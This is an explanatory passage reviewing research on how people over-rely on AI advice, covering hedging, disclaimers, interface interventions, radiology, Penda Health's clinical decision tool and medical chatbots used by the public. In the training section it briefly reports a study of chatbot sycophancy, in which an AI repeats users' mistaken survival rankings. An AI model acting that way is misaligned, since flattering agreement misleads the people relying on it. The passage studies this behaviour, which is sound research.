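As in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the scrutiny was uneven. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users checked or challenged answers more than 70% of the time. Hedges made little difference. Relative to accepting an answer, users were about 10% more likely to check it and about 4% more likely to challenge it when its wording was uncertain. After a refusal, they were 83% more likely to check and 109% more likely to challenge.

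The chatbots' answers often appealed to research, experts or reports, but seldom included anything readers could check. The researchers detected such appeals in 31.9% of answers and a web address in 1.3%. A small manual check suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were false positives. After allowing for that, answers with such appeals still outnumbered answers with a web address by about 16 to 1.

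Transcripts don't record clicks or searches in another window, so the 28.7% doesn't measure the share of answers that people verify. Someone who checked an answer elsewhere and then continued the conversation counts as accepting it, and someone who read the answer and left isn't counted at all. The transcripts also don't show which answers were right, so they can't show whether a challenge was warranted.

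The collections contain only conversations that people shared publicly or agreed to release, and they omit some of what was on the screen. For example, web addresses appear in just 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, a search engine that provides sources with its answers. The sorting was also imperfect. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" ones and 81% of the "accepting" ones.

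### The cost of hedging everything

First-person hedges can reduce reliance on wrong answers, but putting one in every answer may also reduce reliance on correct ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated trivia task in which people saw how an answer was worded and decided whether to rely on it or look the question up. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". The published rates are all multiples of 4%, so each probably rests on about 25 responses, and small differences between phrases mean little.

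Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers with the same confidence and accuracy as the graded advisor from earlier, which got 54 out of 60 right at 90% confidence and 26 out of 40 right at 65%. If people respond to the wording at the rates above, the expected results are as follows.

| Wording | Right answers used | Wrong answers used | Questions looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure" on all 100 | 70.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
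| "I'm not sure" on all 100 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 96.0 |
| "I'm sure" on the 60, "I'm not sure" on the 40 | 48.6 | 5.8 | 45.6 |
| "I'm sure" on the 60, "I'm fairly sure" on the 40 | 65.2 | 14.8 | 20.0 |

If the chatbot hedges every answer, people use almost none of the wrong ones, but they look up 96 questions, so it saves them almost no work. If using a wrong answer is as bad as doing five searches, and searches always succeed, hedging everything and hedging nothing are equally bad, each the equivalent of 100 searches. Saying "I'm not sure" only on the 40 doubtful answers reduces the total to about 75. The milder "I'm fairly sure" reduces it only to 94, because people still use most of the wrong answers that come with it.

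These figures apply only if people keep reacting to the words in the same way. After a while they would probably discount a hedge that opens every answer, much as people in the dots experiment learned to correct for underconfident percentages. The hedge would then be useless as a warning on the answers that need one. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, recommends first-person hedges but cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises testing them with a system's actual users.

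A permanent notice has the same weakness as a universal hedge, because it applies equally to every answer. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which ChatGPT's standard warning that it can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. They found more promise in specific information. Cabrera and colleagues found that descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

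A general warning may not protect the organisation much either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

Developers have also added cues that apply to particular answers. Kim and colleagues reported that by 2025, products including ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot gave clickable sources. These links make answers easier to check, but they don't indicate which answers most need checking. Token probabilities could help identify those answers, but Steyvers and colleagues noted in 2024 that chatbots do not usually display them.

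## Wrong chatbot answers to questions people could have left blank

Experiments on reliance usually ask for an answer to every question, so they can't show whether an AI makes people less willing to admit they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and could leave any of them blank or write "I don't know".

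Some participants could also get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, because language models tend to make up answers to such questions. For example, some participants got the answer that Agatha wears finger waves, but she wears a braid around her head.

### Fewer blanks and fewer right answers

In the first experiment, the AI answered live and failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. To avoid this, the replication (1b) and all later experiments used three stored answers per question from the first experiment and showed one at random. In the last three experiments, some people also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for a blank.

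| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
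| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People left fewer blanks in Experiment 2, perhaps because also being asked how confident they were in each answer encouraged them to guess. Among unpaid participants, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI, close to the 28% they got right. With the AI, average confidence was 75.9, although they got only 10% right.

If people had used the AI only to fill in blanks, they would still have got about 28% right. So some of them must have accepted the AI's wrong answers when they knew the right ones or could have worked them out.

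In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared unrequested beside every question, as AI summaries now do in many search engines. People declined to answer less often, and the drop was about as large as when they had to request the advice. The unpaid group got 7% right, hardly more than the roughly 6% they would have got by copying every AI answer. One of the 18 stored answers counts as correct, because the researchers' own list of acceptable answers includes that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green.

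### What payment changed

Payment made people more careful with the AI. In experiment 2, paid participants requested its advice on 4.93 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants. In experiment 3, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. With the AI available, payment raised the share of right answers by 6 to 7 percentage points in all three experiments. Paid and unpaid participants got the same advice, so the improvement must have come from how they used it. Without the AI, payment raised accuracy only in experiment 2.

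Even so, following the AI cost people money. In experiment 3, the payment rule implies an average loss of about half a cent per question for people without the AI and about 6 cents for people with it. Someone who left every question blank would have done better than the average person in either group.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, and that access to the AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments supported the second prediction. In experiment 3, for example, payment raised the rate of declining by 9 points without the AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that payment and access to AI acted largely independently.

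That conclusion depends on measuring the effects in percentage points. In proportional terms, access to the AI made unpaid participants in experiment 3 about 95% less likely to decline to answer, and paid ones about 81% less likely. Payment therefore seemed to weaken the AI's effect, though it remained large. The stakes were also very small, and larger ones might have had more effect.

### Why the researchers used wrong advice

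When an AI is usually right, it is sensible to replace "I don't know" with its answer, so we learn little about people's judgement if they leave fewer questions blank. Marcoccia and colleagues used advice that was almost always wrong, so they could rule out the possibility that people left fewer blanks because the AI had given them correct information.

But nothing in the experiment showed participants that the advice was wrong. The researchers briefly tried the same questions on three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but were often right on the other five. So a participant could reasonably expect a modern chatbot to know Agatha's hairstyle, even though this one got it wrong.

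Many participants may also have been right to answer, given what they believed. A right answer earned paid participants as much as a wrong one cost them, so answering made sense if they thought they were more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants with the AI in experiment 2 reported an average confidence of 73.5. If we read that figure as a probability, their mistake was to believe the AI's answers, and answering was sensible given that belief. Unpaid participants lost nothing for a wrong answer, so they gained nothing by leaving a question blank.

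We therefore can't tell from the experiments how often AI misleads people in everyday use, or whether people are worse off with it overall. If the AI in experiment 3 had been right on more than about 47% of the questions, someone who copied every answer would have earned more than the average person working alone. We also don't know whether AI reduces "I don't know" answers as much when it is usually right, or on subjects other than films.

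### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on seven reasoning puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. They had no separate option to decline to answer.

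In the first experiment, people with access to the AI consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. People without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when its advice was wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They average 51%, so access to the AI slightly improved results overall, even though the AI was wrong about half the time. Access also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%.

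Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but still directs the reasoning. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it in 73% of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 20%, they overrode it with the right answer, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7%, they rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one.

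These labels go beyond what the experiment measured. People count as having surrendered even if they thought hard about the AI's explanation and found it convincing, or would have made the same mistake alone. The second case must have been common, because people without the AI got more than half the puzzles wrong. The 14-point drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong is a better guide to how much harm the wrong advice did.

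In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group overrode wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%). Few other measures have improved both people's rejection of wrong advice and their use of right advice. The researchers always combined payment with feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped.

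Payment and feedback raised accuracy more on a puzzle people did without the AI (from 42% to 64%) than on puzzles where the AI was wrong (from 31% to 46%). Wrong advice was therefore associated with a loss of about 12 points in the control group and 19 points in the group with payment and feedback.

### When it is reasonable not to check

Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender can be rational, because deferring to a system that performs better than oneself may give the best results. Checking an answer, like opening a source link, is worthwhile only if it saves more time on average than it takes. Suppose an advisor is right 99% of the time and a five-minute check catches every error. The check saves an average of 36 seconds if an error would waste an hour and 12 minutes if it would waste 20 hours, so it is worth making only in the second case.

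That 99% has to apply to the kind of question being asked, and people rarely have a separate track record for each topic. Using the AI doesn't necessarily give them one either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answers adjusted their reliance to how reliable the AI was, while those who didn't learn them showed no significant adjustment. In one experiment, reliance was already 83% on the first trial, so people didn't need to see a run of good answers before trusting the AI.

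Accepting an answer without checking it can hinder learning even when the answer is right, if the person needed to learn how to find it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to less time spent on mathematics problems and poorer retention, a decline it did not find with calculators or search engines. The paper attributes the difference to surrender, since a calculator leaves the student to work out which calculation to do.

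### Answering before seeing the advice

One way to make people think about a question is to withhold the AI's answer until they have given their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied this and other "cognitive forcing functions", interface changes that interrupt quick acceptance of advice, and reported that they can reduce overreliance. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) caution that such measures also require more effort and may lead people to reject good advice.

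Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested what other measures add when people already answer first. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and two photographs of jars in which to estimate the number of beans. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers controlled whether the advice was good or bad. One group saw the plain advice, and each of the others saw it with one change:

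- a disclaimer after every answer, reminding people to verify it
- coloured highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- an argument or calculation that stopped short of stating the answer.

The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Advice shown | Adopted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Rate of adopting right advice ÷ rate of adopting wrong advice |
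|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

People who saw the plain advice adopted wrong answers 56% of the time, so answering first doesn't prevent overreliance. Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seemed to reject more correct advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio in the last column (p = 0.04).

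This is weak support for disclaimers. Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the bean-counting task. Like any permanent notice, it also did not indicate which advice was wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the question, and Bo and colleagues expect that effect to fade as people get used to the warning.

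Leaving the answer unstated had a clearer drawback in the bean task. People had to finish the calculation themselves, and the share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. On the logic questions, people across all groups gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones.

### Adapting the interface to the user's trust

A measure that makes everyone more cautious will hurt people who already rely on the AI too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore adjusted the measure to each person's current trust. People without specialist training answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust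 in the AI from 0 to 10.

Doctors' trust in the AI at the start of a problem predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive system gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5 and reasons that answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. In a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group, this reduced the rejection of right advice at low trust from 65% to 44% and the acceptance of wrong advice at high trust from 56% to 42%. Showing an explanation every time was less useful, and in the diagnosis task, explanations supporting the AI's answer in every case made doctors less accurate.

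Srinivasan and Thomason also tried changing the pace of the interaction without giving users more information. Forcing a 10-second pause when users' trust was high reduced overreliance. Showing a message that the AI was "thinking" when trust was low did not reduce underreliance, and the message was untrue because the system did no extra reasoning.

Each group had only 20 doctors. The method also depends on people rating their trust after every problem, having just seen the right answer, and a normal chatbot doesn't have that information. When the researchers tried to infer trust from the record of the interaction instead, they could not reliably detect when it was low or high. High trust isn't a problem when it matches the AI's reliability, and giving people reasons to doubt a very accurate AI could make their decisions worse.

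Liu and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in people's on-screen behaviour. They recorded 77 people solving a quiz, summarising an article and planning a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. People who accepted more of the errors tended to skip the instructions and paste whole sections of the chatbot's text, while those who accepted fewer tended to read the task carefully and edit what they pasted. A chatbot could respond to such behaviour without asking users how much they trust it, but the study shows only a correlation and did not test such a chatbot.

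### Training users

Training users doesn't require any change to the chatbot. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students used a chatbot for a science task, some after attending a workshop on language models. When they accepted a vague prompt that the researchers had suggested, workshop students asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. This change in habits is promising, but asking more questions doesn't guarantee better decisions. Some of the heavy overreliers whom Liu and colleagues observed hesitated and asked follow-up questions, then accepted the wrong answer.

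*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested another training exercise, in which people played the part of a language model being trained. Afterwards, they rated their own knowledge of AI higher than a control group rated theirs (55.2 against 51.4). These ratings don't measure whether people got better at rejecting wrong advice.

Even when people answer first, a chatbot that sees their answer may agree with it whether it is right or wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied this in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*. Sixty people ranked items by their importance for survival, first alone and then with an AI, both before and after training in how to write prompts. After the training, the AI repeated people's mistaken rankings less often, so its advice improved. Errors from the conversation still carried over into the results, and the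 researchers conclude that training users may not be enough without changes to the AI systems.

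## Medical advice to radiologists, clinic staff and the public

How well people can check medical advice depends on their training and on what they can examine. A radiologist who gets a prediction about an X-ray can look at the image again, and a clinician can examine the patient. Someone at home with a severe headache can describe it to a chatbot but has few ways to check the reply. Researchers have tested AI advice with all three groups, and the most highly trained did not always benefit the most.

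### Radiologists and predicted probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists diagnose patients from a pool of 324 past cases at Stanford's hospital. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the round, they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both or neither. Some diagnosed the same patients with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.

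The AI was an academic model from 2019, trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible abnormality without using the clinical history. Before they started, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its predictions for 50 example patients. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared all the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

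By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it was unsure. The AI also helped when they would have been unsure without it, but made them less accurate when they would have been confident that nothing was wrong. Distrust doesn't seem to explain this, because only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

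### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who combines information correctly can't become less accurate on average by getting more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for errors in how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. Their model uses log-odds, as the model of the dots experiment did:

log-odds of final estimate = d × (log-odds of own estimate) + b × (evidence from the AI).

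A person who combines the AI's evidence with their own perfectly has b = 1 and d = 1, and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The researchers estimate that the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, which means they gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI recommendations, found the same tendency.

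Automation neglect, which means giving the AI's evidence too little weight, can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate. That error alone would still have moved their estimates in the right direction, but not far enough. The second error, signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading when both come from the same X-ray.

Suppose 15% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance that this patient has it, while the AI gives 30%. If both figures come from the same shadow, and the AI reads shadows at least as well as the radiologist, the radiologist should move down towards 30%. But a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent compares it with the 15% base rate and takes it as new evidence of disease. In log-odds, that evidence is −0.85 − (−1.73), or about 0.89.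 With the estimated weights, the final log-odds are

0.88 × (−0.41) + 0.26 × 0.89 = −0.13,

or about 47%. The radiologist has moved away from the AI's figure and probably away from the truth. This fits the results, in which radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%.

In this example, giving the AI more weight would make things worse. A radiologist with b = 1 and d = 1 who still treated the prediction as independent would end up at 62%. So training radiologists to trust an accurate AI more could backfire unless they also learn how much its evidence overlaps with theirs.

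Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, while these errors persist, it is best to leave most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. In the fact-checking experiment, run by two of the same researchers, dividing up the cases also worked better than showing people the AI's probabilities. Still, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

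The experiment gave radiologists no feedback on their diagnoses and little time to get used to the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over a longer period, as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the cases the software flagged, but only 12% by the second year. We can't tell from agreement rates whether they learned that the software was usually right or became less inclined to check it. Patient mortality did not change.

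### Deciding how many people read a mammogram

Before any radiologist looked at a mammogram in the Swedish trial MASAI, software had determined whether one or two would read it. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored the mammograms of about 53,000 women from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

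In earlier results, this arrangement reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers without raising the false-positive rate (The ASCO Post, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*). Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that screening misses fewer dangerous ones, so the final results, from January 2026, focus on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due.

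HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This is the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, but it amounts to about 82 women against 93, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial's main conclusion is only that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The evidence that it was better comes from sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, which was significantly higher than the comparison group's 73.8% (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

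MASAI can't show how much of the benefit came from the highlighting and how much from reserving second readers for the riskiest images. A screening programme that plans to adopt both can still use the result, because the trial tested the software, the radiologists and the division of work together.

### A safety net for clinic staff

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship treat most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for mistakes in the electronic record of a visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the patient's complaint, the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record so far to the model. The model returns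 a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety problem and opens a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can leave the plan unchanged even after a red alert.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit in which the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri could check the alert on the spot by examining the boy, so unlike the radiologists in the X-ray experiment, she didn't have to combine two probabilities.

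Korom and colleagues, of Penda and OpenAI, compared nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of its clinicians. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are estimates calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

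| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The physicians judged only written records. The tool encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement, especially for history and examination, may be in the notes rather than the care. The physicians also agreed only moderately about which visits contained errors.

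### Getting staff to act on alerts

An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Automatic alerts meant clinicians no longer had to ask, but the timing and threshold of the alerts caused new problems. When Penda tried running the model just before a patient went to the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to change. When the threshold was too low, clinicians got tired of the frequent alerts and might start to ignore them.

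Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians without access to it, recording the alerts they would have seen. At first, about 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches, discussed cases in which an alert had helped, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the introductory month, a difference too small to be statistically significant, and 13% lower afterwards. Penda had also improved the software in the meantime, so coaching may not explain the whole change.

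Rewarding people for clearing red alerts makes them follow wrong alerts as well as right ones, so the value of the reward depends on how well the colours identify errors. The reviewing physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, 35% that ended with yellow and 21% that ended with green. The diagnosis colours were therefore informative, but green did not rule out an error. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so those signals were almost no help in identifying errors.

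Some clinicians may have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first signal for any part was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% among those without it. However, visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it.

### Better records, but no clear benefit to patients

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, versus 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such calls are also a poor measure of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those whose medication was all appropriate (12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

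*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues designed to measure patient outcomes at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Follow-up calls reached nearly all the patients, compared with about 39% in the earlier study. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool judged each reported problem. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

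Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR reported this estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the raw count was slightly higher with the tool.

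The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

The officers' records did improve. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a better plan in the record may not always have meant better treatment.

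The effect on patients may have been small partly because officers often didn't follow good advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts completely, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 195 of those were cases of complete compliance, so the experts found no good reason for at least 521 of the 805 departures from the advice. Unlike the earlier study, this one added no incentives to use the tool.

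### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), also tested GPT-4o, among other models, with people who had no clinical role. In the study, 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios and were asked to imagine that they were the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

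Some participants had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 (from Meta) or Command R+ (from Cohere). Those in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
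| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a rate of at most about 48% for the control group. The control group was also more likely to identify the most serious conditions. It chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, and the overall rate was 43%. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

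The first three rows of the table show that information was lost at two points. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 69% of conversations. The researchers read 30 conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

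At least another 34 percentage points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Part of the loss comes from the scoring, since an answer with fewer conditions is less likely to include a relevant one.

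The participants were also healthy people acting out a script. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a few paragraphs can convey and has a stronger reason to describe it fully, but may also be frightened or confused. So we can't infer from the experiment exactly how often real patients would make mistakes.

### Testing people and models together

Tests of medical knowledge could not reveal the problem these chatbot users had, because knowledge was not the main obstacle. Bean and colleagues tested the models on medical licensing examination questions covering the same topics as their scenarios. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model scored higher on the questions than people using it scored on the scenario, and the two scores were largely uncorrelated. The examination questions state the relevant symptoms clearly and require only that the model pick an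 answer, so they do not test whether a user mentions the right symptoms or chooses well among the model's suggestions.

The researchers replaced each participant with a language model that played the same part. These simulated patients hold a conversation, which seems to bring them closer to real use. However, they did better than the real users, their results varied less, and their scores correlated only weakly with real users' scores. One likely reason is that a language model with the scenario in its instructions can report symptoms more completely, and use the answer more consistently, than a person can.

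The researchers concluded that current models were not ready for use in direct patient care, according to Nature Asia (2026). They based that conclusion on models from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms or giving one clear recommendation, but a higher examination score wouldn't show that their users make better decisions.

GPT-4o seems to have helped Penda's clinicians more than it helped the British public. The studies measured different things, so they can't be compared exactly, but the conditions of use may explain part of the difference. At Penda, a trained person collected the information, the software passed the whole record to the model, and the clinician could examine the patient again after an alert. Members of the public had to do all of this without training or software that prompted them for missing facts.

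Evaluators should therefore measure the model alone, people alone, and people using the model, in the setting where people will use it. Evaluators also need an outcome that doesn't depend on how well someone writes up the case. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had physicians at two clinics in Nigeria examine the same patients as the health workers, and used laboratory tests for common conditions.

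If the combination does badly, evaluators also need to know where it failed, because a patient leaving out a symptom calls for a different remedy than a clinician ignoring a correct alert. Transcripts can reveal the first problem. Penda's silent recordings help with the second by showing which alerts clinicians would have seen if the tool had displayed them.

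## Tests of whether language models exercise judgement

The chatbots in the British medical experiment did well on examination questions but did not help their users much. One explanation is that users left out symptoms and chose poorly among the chatbots' suggestions. Several philosophers and scientists defend a broader explanation, that language models predict what a good answer would look like but never judge whether an answer is good. Test scores cannot settle this claim if it is about something inside the model. But it also seems to imply that models will choose badly when no rule decides the case, which researchers tested several times in 2026.

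### Reckoning and judgement

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made an early version of the claim in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and was troubled by how readily people confided in it. Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which he thought required human judgement. He concluded that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom.

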